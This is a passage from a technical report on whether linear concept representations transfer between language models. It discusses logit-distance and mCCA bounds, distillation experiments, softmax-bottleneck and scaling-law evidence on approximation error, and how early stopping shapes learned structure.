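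A fairly simple experiment could show how common such pairs are among language models. Researchers would train one architecture several times on the same corpus with different random seeds. At many points during training, they would compare each pair of runs on the same unseen text, measuring the average KL divergence and the mCCA of the embeddings just before the softmax. If the mCCA rose towards 1 whenever the divergence became small, premise 4 would be a sound rule for networks that training produces. Pairs with a small divergence and a low mCCA would show that training can produce the cases the theorem permits. A brief search found no 2026 study that reports both measures for the same pairs of language models, and Nielsen and colleagues list experiments on language models as future work.

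Two networks can both get closer to the true distribution while their predictions become less alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the runs' predictions became more alike as all of them learned the overall frequencies of tokens. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, their predictions diverged sharply as the runs began to use context, even though each run's loss kept falling.

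The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. When the next token was rare, the runs ended further apart than at initialization. In a list of example tokens, the mid-range divergences were about 0.41 and the highest was 2.87. The models' divergences are far above the nearly zero level at which the theorem is most surprising, and Fehlauer and colleagues didn't compare the embeddings.

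Other studies compare internal vectors but don't supply the missing evidence. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that three seeds of a language model have similar patterns of similarity between their layers. It measures those similarities within each run, so the result doesn't establish that a linear map relates one run's vectors to another's. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) applies a form of canonical correlation to separately trained models, but for models trained on next-token prediction it averages the final-layer vectors over a whole text, whereas the theorem concerns the vector for a single context.

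The choice of score can reverse the result. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale but not other linear maps. The average CKA was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds higher CKA among untrained models in middle layers, and attributes it to a few activation dimensions with very large values. The two papers report opposite results for nearest-neighbour overlap, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The overlap was higher for untrained models in the first paper and three to six times higher for trained models in the second. A test of premise 4 would therefore need untrained networks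 as a baseline and a score such as mCCA, which, unlike CKA, ignores every invertible linear map.

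## Conditions under which a small error preserves linear structure

The KL divergence between the original four-word network and the rearranged one is very small, but the two are far apart under a distance that weights every token's log-odds equally. Nielsen and colleagues have proved versions of premise 4 for two such distances.

The earlier one is the log-likelihood variance distance. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) take each token's log-ratio against a pivot token and use its standard deviation across contexts to put different tokens on a common scale. If two networks are within ε of each other in this distance, a measure of dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. With 768 dimensions, keeping the dissimilarity below 0.1 requires ε below 0.000065. In the paper's simulations, wider networks tended to be closer in this distance.

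### The logit distance

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues introduced a simpler measure, the logit distance. First shift each network's unembeddings so that they average to zero. This changes no probability, and it makes the logits for every context add up to zero. Let u(x) be the list of logits that one network computes for context x, and u′(x) the other network's list. Then

d_logit² = average over contexts of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

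where ‖·‖² adds the squared differences over all k tokens. For a single context, the same number results from taking the difference in log-odds for every pair of tokens, squaring it, adding over pairs and dividing by k. No probabilities appear as weights.

In the four-word example, the two networks' logits after a "king" context differ only for "man" and "woman", by ρ and −ρ. The squared logit distance is therefore 2ρ², as it is for the other three kinds of context. As ρ rises from 3 to 12, the logit distance rises from 4.2 to 17, even though the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

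The logit distance is also a metric. It is zero only if the networks' probabilities are equal, it is the same in both directions, and, unlike KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality.

### From logits to embeddings

For two networks with m embedding dimensions, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mCCA ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (m μ_m).

μ_m is the mth largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first network's logits, computed over many contexts. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the logits along one direction, and at most m are nonzero because the logits are linear functions of m coordinates. If μ_m is zero, the network doesn't use all m dimensions and the theorem doesn't apply.

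The second network's logits are linear in its embedding, so they are a linear prediction of the first network's logits, with a mean squared error of d_logit². The best linear prediction therefore has an error of at most d_logit². A dimension with canonical correlation c leaves a fraction 1 − c² of its variance unexplained, and each dimension contributes a variance of at least μ_m, so the sum of 1 − c² over all dimensions is at most d_logit²/μ_m. Since 1 − c is at most 1 − c², dividing by m gives the bound.

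For the four-word networks, both eigenvalues equal ρ², so the bound is 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0, while the true mCCA is 0.5. Lengthening the unembeddings lowers the KL divergence but doesn't improve this bound, because the distance and the eigenvalues grow by the same factor.

The smallest eigenvalue matters because a network can lose a weak dimension with little change in its logits. Suppose a two-dimensional network has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.1, and a second network has the same strong dimension but a tiny, unrelated coordinate in place of the weak one. The squared logit distance is then about 0.1, a thousandth of the logits' total variance, yet one of the two canonical correlations is zero. The bound gives 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.1) = 0.5, which equals the actual mCCA.

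Such losses can occur even when mCCA is high. A score of 0.99 over 768 dimensions is possible even if seven dimensions have no linear relation at all, and a concept could lie in one of them. Perfect scores for both the embeddings and the unembeddings also don't imply equal predictions, because the two linear maps need not match each other.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a second measure of dissimilarity. They take the linear map that the proof of exact identifiability builds from a pivot and m other tokens, apply it to the second network's embeddings, and average the squared error over every choice of tokens. The square root of this average is at most √(2m/(k − 1)) · d_logit/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value among all the matrices of unembedding differences. With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, there are more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰ such matrices, too many to find σ_min by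 checking each one.

### Whether a concept carries over

A separate theorem concerns a single concept. Suppose a linear probe with weight matrix W on the first network's embeddings exactly reproduces the probabilities of the concept's values. If the unembeddings span the space, then W = LA for some matrix A, where the columns of L are the unembeddings. It follows that Wᵀf(x) = Aᵀu(x), so the probe's scores are linear combinations of the network's logits u(x), with coefficients given by A.

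The same recipe works on the second network's logits, and because those are linear in its embedding, the result is again a linear probe. The scores of the two probes differ by Aᵀ(u − u′), whose length is at most ‖A‖ times that of u − u′. (The operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector.) The KL divergence between two softmax distributions is at most half the squared difference between their scores. The best linear probe on the second network therefore has an expected KL divergence from the concept's true probabilities of at most

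½ ‖A‖² d_logit².

If ‖A‖ is 0.1 and the squared logit distance is 10, the bound is 0.05 nats. For a yes-or-no concept, always guessing 50 per cent gives a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a bound above that provides no information. ‖A‖ is large when the unembeddings barely vary along the concept's direction.

This guarantee is closer to what interpretability researchers want than a high mCCA, because it applies to the concept they have chosen. However, it assumes that the probe is exact on the first network. Nielsen and colleagues expect a small logit distance to also preserve parallel difference vectors and relational linearity, but leave the analysis to future work.

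### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Training lowers KL divergence, so these results would rescue premise 4 if a small KL divergence implied a small logit distance. It does if both networks give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, for some τ below one third:

2 KL ≤ d_logit² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

The lowest probability can't exceed one divided by the number of tokens, so for 50,000 tokens the largest possible τ is 1/50,000, whose logarithm is −10.82. The factor is then 4 × 117.1 × 50,000, or about 2.3 × 10⁷, and guaranteeing a squared logit distance of at most 1 requires a KL divergence of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. This is the formula's most favourable case, and it applies only to a network that gives all tokens the same probability in every context. Any useful language model has a much smaller τ, and therefore a much larger factor.

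A squared distance of 1 may be stricter than necessary, since it sums differences over 50,000 logits. Suppose each logit has a variance of 1 across contexts and the variance spreads evenly over all dimensions. Then mμ_m is 50,000, and a squared distance of 5,000 is enough for an mCCA of 0.9. But if the lowest probability is 10⁻⁸, the factor is about 1.4 × 10¹¹, and the KL divergence must again be below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats, which is far smaller than the excess loss of real language models.

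No proof could remove the division by τ, as a two-outcome example from Nielsen and colleagues shows. One distribution gives the rare outcome a probability of 2τ, and the other gives it τ. When τ is one in a million, the KL divergence is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, but the squared logit distance stays at 0.24 however small τ becomes. Replacing KL divergence with its symmetric variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, doesn't remove the division either.

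An upper bound that is too large to be useful is not evidence that two networks differ, because it has to cover the worst possible pair. If two networks have a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the squared distance between their logits is at least 0.02, and the upper bound on it is no lower than 234,000. The actual value could be anywhere in between, and if it is close to 0.02, the networks' embeddings are almost linearly related.

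### Training students to match logits

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference between the two measures using distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. They trained each teacher on labelled data with cross-entropy. One group of students then minimized the KL divergence from the teacher, a second the squared logit distance, and a third the sum of absolute logit differences. They measured the results on test data and averaged them over five teachers with five students each.

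The synthetic dataset has two-dimensional inputs, seven labels and two-dimensional embeddings. CIFAR-100 consists of photographs in 100 classes, and its networks used 50-dimensional embeddings. Each SUB image is a generated picture of a bird from one of 33 classes, with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The SUB networks used ten-dimensional embeddings. The SUB teachers learned to predict both class and attribute from the embedding, while the students copied only the class outputs.

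| Dataset | What the student matched | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | mCCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 0.999 | | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Logits, squared or absolute | 0.999 | | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logits | 0.493 | | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logits | 0.492 | | 0.767 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
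| SUB | Squared logits | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| SUB | Absolute logits | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The SUB students trained on KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers did (0.93 against 0.91), but a linear probe could barely recover the attribute from their embeddings. The same probe reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the teachers' embeddings, and guessing gives 0.03. The teacher outputs that the students copied still contained the attribute information. If the 33 class unembeddings span the ten dimensions, the class logits determine the teacher's embedding up to a linear map, including the part that encodes the attribute. Much of that information can lie in the logits of improbable classes, where errors have little effect on KL divergence.

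The logit-trained students also lost some of the attribute. Their accuracy fell by 17 to 20 percentage points even though their mCCA was 0.99, so a nearly perfect average correlation doesn't guarantee that a probe will work equally well.

The experiment doesn't isolate the situation in the theorem, where the KL divergence is tiny but the embeddings are unrelated. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits also ended with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. The poor representations of the KL-trained students may therefore partly reflect incomplete optimization. The results still show that high accuracy and training on KL divergence are not enough to preserve linear structure in small image networks.

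Matching logits also requires a teacher. A text corpus records which token came next, not the true logits, so pre-training can't minimize the logit distance from the true distribution. Nielsen and colleagues add that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be noise, which a student would copy.

### An objective that penalizes nonlinearity

Small errors are less damaging under some other training objectives. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains an encoder on pairs of related views, such as two frames of a video. The alignment part of the loss pulls the embeddings of the two views together. Another part pushes the overall distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, so that the encoder can't map everything to one point.

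The theorem assumes that N independent standard Gaussian latent variables, z, generate the data. The second view comes from z′ = rz + √(1 − r²)·noise, where r is the correlation between views. The encoder receives only an unknown function of z. If it minimizes the alignment loss exactly and its embeddings are standard Gaussian, those embeddings are a rotation or reflection of z.

The loss directly penalises nonlinearity. An embedding coordinate has a correlation between views of r if it is linear in z, r² if it is purely quadratic and r³ if it is purely cubic. If a fraction w of a coordinate's variance changes from linear to quadratic, the correlation drops by wr(1 − r) and the alignment loss rises by 2wr(1 − r). With r = 0.9, making 5 per cent of the variance quadratic raises the alignment loss by 0.009.

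The approximate theorem uses two errors. The first, δ, is the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, after an adjustment for the total variance of the embeddings. The second, ε, measures how far the embeddings' covariance matrix is from the identity. With D = δ/(2r(1 − r)), some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

average of ‖embedding − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

If N = 8, r = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.05, then D is 0.05 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.10² = 0.06, less than 1 per cent of the latent variables' total variance of 8. With r = 0.99, the same errors give a bound of 0.71, because quadratic and linear functions are then almost equally predictable and the loss differs little between them.

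Next-token cross-entropy contains no such penalty. The result is also structural, unlike the logit-distance bounds, but it requires a strong assumption about the data. Klindt and colleagues prove that, within the class of processes they consider, the exact guarantee holds only for Gaussian latent variables.

In simulations, their bound held in all but two runs, which had errors near zero. They attribute these exceptions to sampling noise. They also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled joint angles from the Gaussian process with r = 0.99, a linear map recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. When they used frames from the arm's goal-directed movements, a linear function of the angles never explained more than half of the embeddings' variance. Those movements violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation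 caused the poor linear fit.

### Earlier layers

The logit-distance bounds cover only the vector just before the softmax. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues split a network into an encoder f, which computes the intermediate representation, and a remainder g, which turns it into the output. They require g to be locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L, so it stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L.

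If two networks have equal outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). One can get from the second representation to the first by applying g′ and then undoing g. When neither step changes distances much, the combined map nearly preserves them, and a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift. Nelson and colleagues show that the two representations agree up to a rigid motion with an error of at most

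c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. The error applies to essentially every input, not just to the average. It vanishes when L is zero, but it grows quickly at first: the square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1.

One experiment used pairs of autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, trained on handwritten digits. Each decoder had three layers and an adjustable leak α, the slope applied to negative inputs. The decoder's constant is at most 1/α³, so it is 1 for a fully linear decoder (α = 1) and at most 8 for α = 0.5. Pairs with a lower estimated constant agreed better after the best rigid alignment.

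This theorem compares two exact minimizers of the population loss. Its error term comes from the nonlinear layers above the representation, not from unfinished training, so the theorem doesn't replace premise 4. Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat finite samples or imperfect optimization. A bound for the intermediate layers of a real language model would have to combine their argument with a limit on the difference in outputs.

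### What a practitioner can check

| Result | What must be small | Further requirements | What a practitioner can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distance and mCCA | Logit distance | Smallest eigenvalue well above zero | Both, for two available networks |
| Logit distance and concepts | Logit distance and ‖A‖ | A probe that is exact on the first network | Both, though real probes are only approximate |
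| KL divergence and logit distance | KL divergence relative to τ | A lower limit on every probability | Both on sampled contexts, but the bound is usually empty |
| Klindt and colleagues | Alignment and covariance errors | Independent Gaussian latent variables | Covariance error; the rest only in simulations |
| Nelson and colleagues | Distortion by the later layers | Exact minimizers | Distortion at sampled points, which may miss the worst case |

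A small logit distance is the easiest of these conditions to check between two networks with the same vocabulary. The check requires running both on the same contexts and subtracting their centred logits. A researcher who has distilled a model could use it to judge whether the teacher's probes are likely to work on the student.

The transfer argument depends on the distance between a trained network and the true distribution, which nobody can measure for natural text. Estimating the true log-odds of a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would take hundreds of millions of continuations of the same context, but most long contexts occur only once. If a token is impossible after some context, both its true log-odds and the distance are infinite.

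Comparing two training runs can still provide evidence against a small distance from the true distribution. If the logit distance between the runs is 100, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them is 50 or more away from the true distribution. Close agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the distance is small, because both could make the same errors on improbable tokens.

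## Models that cannot fit the data distribution exactly

Premise 1 of the transfer argument, realizability, is false if no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true probabilities. The minimum population loss is then higher than the entropy of the text. Since the loss equals entropy plus expected KL divergence, the minimizer is the available model with the smallest expected divergence from the true distribution.

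Linear identifiability still partly holds for these models, because Roeder and colleagues' proof compares two networks with each other and never uses the true distribution. If exactly one distribution in the class is closest to the true one, every minimizer produces it, and under the diversity condition the minimizers' embeddings agree up to a linear map. Theorems about the variables behind the data no longer apply, because they assume an exact fit. For example, Zhou and Klindt's proof sets the network's log-ratios equal to the true ones, which is impossible for a network with too few dimensions.

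### Two concepts and one dimension

Suppose every context points to "king", "queen", "man" or "woman", and the four kinds of context are equally common. The next word has the gender that the context indicates 90 per cent of the time and, independently, the indicated rank 70 per cent of the time. After a context that points to "king", the true probabilities are 0.63 for "king", 0.27 for "man", 0.07 for "queen" and 0.03 for "woman". A network with two dimensions can fit this distribution exactly, using one coordinate for gender and one for rank. A network with one dimension has one number for each word and one for each context.

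If the network uses its dimension for gender, it gets the log-odds of gender exactly right and divides the probability evenly between the ranks. The excess loss is log 2 minus the entropy of a 70/30 choice, or 0.082 nats, compared with 0.368 nats if the network uses the dimension for rank. Tilting the direction slightly from gender towards rank also raises the loss. When the network uses the dimension for gender, the contexts for "king" and "man" have the same embedding, so no probe can recover rank.

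A concept's frequency affects the loss as much as its strength does. Representing a concept that affects one context in a hundred reduces loss by a hundredth as much as representing an equally strong concept that affects them all, so a network with too few dimensions achieves the lowest loss by dropping rare concepts first.

Now suppose the context indicates rank with 90 per cent reliability, the same as for gender. A network that keeps only one of the two concepts has a loss of 0.368 nats, but the following network mixes them and has a loss of 0.357 nats.

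| Word | Unembedding | Embedding of contexts that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 2.04 |
| man | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| queen | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| woman | −1 | −2.04 |

Both concepts now share one direction, so moving an embedding along it changes the odds of both. Gender is still linearly readable, since contexts for male words have positive embeddings. Rank isn't, because no threshold separates the royal contexts, at 2.04 and −0.69, from the others, at 0.69 and −2.04. Swapping the two concepts gives a second network with exactly the same loss, in which rank is readable and gender isn't. No linear map takes one network's embeddings to the other's.

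### The softmax bottleneck

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but text also has far more than two concepts. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) asked whether embedding width limits what a language model can express. They arranged the true log-probabilities in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. A network of width d produces a table of logits with rank at most d. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true table has rank above d + 1, the network predicts the wrong probabilities for at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

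Nobody can compute the rank of the true table. Yang and colleagues argued that it is high because next words depend on context in so many separate ways. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. Yang and colleagues also built a model that avoids the limit by averaging several softmax distributions. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, it lowered test perplexity (the exponential of the loss per word) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, which reduced the loss by about 0.05 nats per word.

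A table can have full rank and still lie very close to one of low rank, so a limit on rank may cause little loss. To measure the effect, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, froze several trained models and fitted new output layers of restricted rank to their embeddings. Performance deteriorated noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, is below that threshold, while models with several thousand dimensions are well above it.

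They also tabulated next-token probabilities for each four-token context in several corpora. Approximating the table with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. Because the table contains probabilities rather than log-probabilities, very improbable tokens barely affect the error.

Width can also affect the loss without limiting what a network can express. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision. They then trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. Every increase in rank lowered the validation loss, and the rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training.

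Godey and Artzi attribute much of this to learning. In five families of trained models, the training signal lost 95 to 99 per cent of its magnitude when passing back through the same narrow layer. They also trained models on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. A transformer of width two can express this language, but models of width 576 failed to learn it properly when the vocabulary was very large, at every learning rate tried. The loss gaps between the eight models therefore can't be used to measure how far the true distribution lies outside the model class.

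A test on Pythia suggests that width isn't the main limit for larger models. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 strings from Pythia's training corpus and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted these frequencies with logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, choosing the vector for each string freely. This fit matched the frequencies much more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the 12-billion-parameter one.

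The comparison favours the free fit because it covered 84,000 strings and didn't have to compute its vectors from text, whereas the networks made about 300 billion predictions in training. Izzo also measured closeness by differences in probability, and improbable tokens contribute little to that measure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that the logits of modern language models are also close to low rank, but this doesn't establish that text has the same property.

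The evidence that limited width raises the loss is therefore good for models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions and weak for larger ones. Premise 1 can still fail in a wide model, because the model's layers may be unable to compute the right embedding from the context.

### How far trained models are from the true distribution

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of the total error. As a formula, the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues is

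L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N counts parameters, D counts training tokens and the constant E is the floor. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) interprets the size term as the cost of patterns that a limited model can't represent, which makes it an estimate of the approximation error. In the original fit of 2022, the floor was 1.69 nats per token and the exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. A re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024 produced the corrected exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37.

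Godey and colleagues adapted the original fit to Pythia by choosing new values for the size term:

L = 1.69 + 119.09/N^0.246 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.395 and the data term is 0.251. Together they give an excess loss of about 0.65 nats per token, mostly from the size term. This split is only illustrative because the floor and the data term come from models trained on a different corpus.

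Such a split is fragile even within one corpus. If every training run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, the two terms shrink together and the fit can't separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to two selections of runs on Wikipedia text and got a coefficient A of 4.26 million for one and 239 for the other.

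A more recent estimate uses newer models and avoids the split. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the losses of 77 public models on web text from August 2026 and fitted a floor plus a single term that falls with model size. They measured loss in nats per byte because models divide text into tokens differently. Their estimated floor is 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334.

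The largest model tested from Delphi, an open model family, has 9.7 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte over three training runs. This is 0.129 nats per byte above the estimated floor, an excess equal to 29 per cent of the loss. At about 4.9 bytes per token, the excess is 0.63 nats per token, with a range of 0.55 to 0.92 across the floor estimates. The larger Delphi models were also trained on more text, so the excess combines approximation, estimation and optimization error.

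Most of the excess is common to the three runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the runs' logits and measured how much the loss fell. By extrapolation, averaging many runs would remove 0.016 nats per byte, about an eighth of the excess. They attribute the rest to limited capacity, although runs that share a corpus and a training procedure can also share errors with other causes. So two such runs can be much closer to each other than either is to the true distribution.

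### Why the floor is not a measured entropy

The floor E is the value at which a fitted curve levels off, far beyond any model in the data. Researchers often equate it with the entropy of text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) does, but a lower floor with a slower decline can fit the same points almost equally well. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a scaling study from particle physics, floors from 0 to about 0.2 fitted equally well, even though the true floor for that task is certainly positive. The fitted exponent also depends on the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out of a fit to Pythia changes the exponent by almost a factor of two.

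The curve may also level off above the entropy. If a family of models keeps some error at every size, perhaps because they all have the same limited context, the fitted floor includes that error. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolated the losses of four models on the same web corpus to unlimited context and obtained four different floors, from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character, so at most one of them can equal the entropy of the text source.

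No independent measurement can establish the true entropy. A model's loss gives only an upper bound (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026), and direct estimates converge extremely slowly as contexts get longer (*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, 2026). Delphi's excess of 0.63 nats therefore depends on an assumed entropy floor, and is larger if the true entropy is below that floor.

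### Whether the errors affect a given concept

The worst-case bound that derives logit distance from KL divergence guarantees nothing unless the divergence is as low as about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Delphi's estimated excess loss is about 16 million times that. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a scaling exponent of 0.313 to the Delphi family. Even if that scaling law held far enough, reaching the required divergence would take roughly 10²³ times as many parameters, so scaling alone won't make the bound informative for language models.

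Models that cannot fit the data distribution exactly may still have linear structure. A divergence of 0.63 nats implies a squared logit distance from the true distribution of at least 1.26, which is tiny when spread over tens of thousands of tokens. The errors may also be in details unrelated to the concept of interest, such as which surname or number comes next. In the first one-dimensional example, the network has an excess loss of 0.082 nats but represents gender perfectly.

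Errors are uneven. Izzo sampled strings of different lengths and frequencies, and for a fifth of them the largest models' probabilities matched the corpus frequencies almost exactly, while a long tail of strings had large errors. But the difficult cases included frequent strings with many plausible continuations, which weakens the reply. Several words could plausibly follow "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, and Jiang and colleagues' theorem uses the log-odds from such contexts.

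Errors can also affect how a model represents the concept itself, as they did in the bird classifiers that learned from a teacher by minimizing KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of these students from two dimensions to ten, and a linear probe recovered the attribute poorly at every width. When the students learned by matching the teacher's logits instead, the probe did better as width increased.

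Researchers could test the reply for a language model by choosing a concept such as gender and collecting short contexts that occur very often in the training corpus. If two words that differ only in gender each follow a context 200 times, the counts give their log-odds with a standard error of about 0.1. Comparing these values with the network's log-odds would give the error for gender alone, and repeating the comparison across model sizes would show whether that error shrinks as fast as the average loss. None of the studies above breaks down the excess loss by concept.

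Researchers could test the cause more directly by generating synthetic text from concepts of known strength and frequency, then training progressively narrower networks on it. If limited capacity removes concepts in the order the one-dimensional example suggests, the concepts that reduce loss the least should become unreadable first, and those that reduce it by similar amounts should begin to share directions.

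## Stopping before convergence and the order in which structure is learned

Premise 3 of the transfer argument, that training reaches a global minimum, is false for large language models partly because developers stop training while the loss is still falling. The compute used in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling either one doubles the compute. Under the formula that Godey and colleagues adapted to Pythia, doubling the training text of the 12-billion-parameter model from 300 to 600 billion tokens would lower its loss by about 0.044 nats, while doubling the number of parameters instead would lower it by about 0.062 nats. A developer with more compute therefore gains more from training a larger model than from training this one for longer. Under the formula, more text would lower the larger model's loss too.

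How much this matters for linear structure depends on which patterns a network learns last.

### The learning curve of a single correlation

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the whole course of training for a very simple network. The network takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. One weight matrix turns the input into a hidden vector and a second turns that vector into the prediction, with no nonlinear step in between. Gradient descent lowers the squared error.

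The singular value decomposition factors the matrix of correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over items with a pattern over properties, and has a strength s. For example, one mode might pair the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between moving and having roots. If the initial weights are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

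Let c be the weight that each of the two layers gives to a mode. The network's output then contains the mode with strength a = c². Gradient descent changes each layer's weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, times the weight in the other layer:

τ dc/dt = c(s − a),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Since a = c², its rate of change is 2c times that of c, so

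τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Near s it levels off. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀:

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)].

The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1). A mode twice as strong therefore takes half as long, apart from a small correction from the logarithm.

This order depends on having two layers. With a single weight matrix, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and all modes that start from zero reach half their final strength at the same time. In the two-layer network, a mode grows slowly at first because the small weights in each layer slow learning in the other.

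### What a probe finds at a given stopping time

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals share four properties, the two plants share four others, and each item has one property of its own. The mode that separates animals from plants then has a strength of 3, and the one that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of 1. Both start at 0.001.

In the hidden vector, an item's position along a mode is proportional to √a. To make the probe's task realistic, we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every hidden coordinate to represent everything else that varies between contexts. The best linear probes then have the following accuracies.

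| Time (in units of τ) | Animal–plant strength | Probe accuracy | Canary–salmon strength | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A run that stops at time 2 has removed 91 per cent of the initial squared error. A researcher who probes it would find a nearly perfect direction for animals against plants and only a faint one for canary against salmon. (Without the noise, a probe could separate the canary from the salmon even before training, because random weights already give them different hidden vectors.)

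The network's predictions at time 2 are also systematically wrong. Its score for "can fly" is 0.52 for the canary and 0.47 for the salmon, where the correct values are 1 and 0. It has learned the average for animals but not the difference between these two. The salmon's score rises to nearly 0.5 before falling back to zero, a pattern Saxe and colleagues call an illusory correlation.

Stopping training early in this model leaves out weak distinctions but doesn't distort the strong ones. More training would recover the missing distinctions, whereas a hidden layer that is too narrow leaves out the weakest ones however long training lasts.

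### When concept steps are most nearly parallel

Early stopping can even improve linear structure. Take "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and suppose gender is a mode of strength 3. A second mode, of strength 1, is an interaction between gender and rank, which makes the step from male to female different for royals and commoners. In the hidden layer, the step from "king" to "queen" is the gender component plus the interaction, and the step from "man" to "woman" is the gender component minus the interaction. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is

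(a_gender − a_interaction) / (a_gender + a_interaction).

If both modes start at 0.001, as before, the cosine is 0 at the start of training. It climbs to 0.98 by time 1.5, when the network has learned most of the gender mode and almost none of the interaction. It then falls to 0.60 at time 4 and eventually to 0.50. A network stopped at time 1.5 would therefore have almost parallel steps, unlike the fully trained network.

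Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, proved that such an overshoot occurs in a class of linear networks with two binary concepts if the concept is stronger than the interaction in the inputs and targets taken together. The final cosine depends only on the data, and their formula also gives 0.50 for this example. Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. With very small weights, a run of any practical length would end while the steps were still almost parallel.

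The cosine affects how well a probe trained on one group of examples works on another. Yang, Saxe and Latham show that if a probe is trained to recognise shape using only red objects, its error on blue objects falls as the cosine rises.

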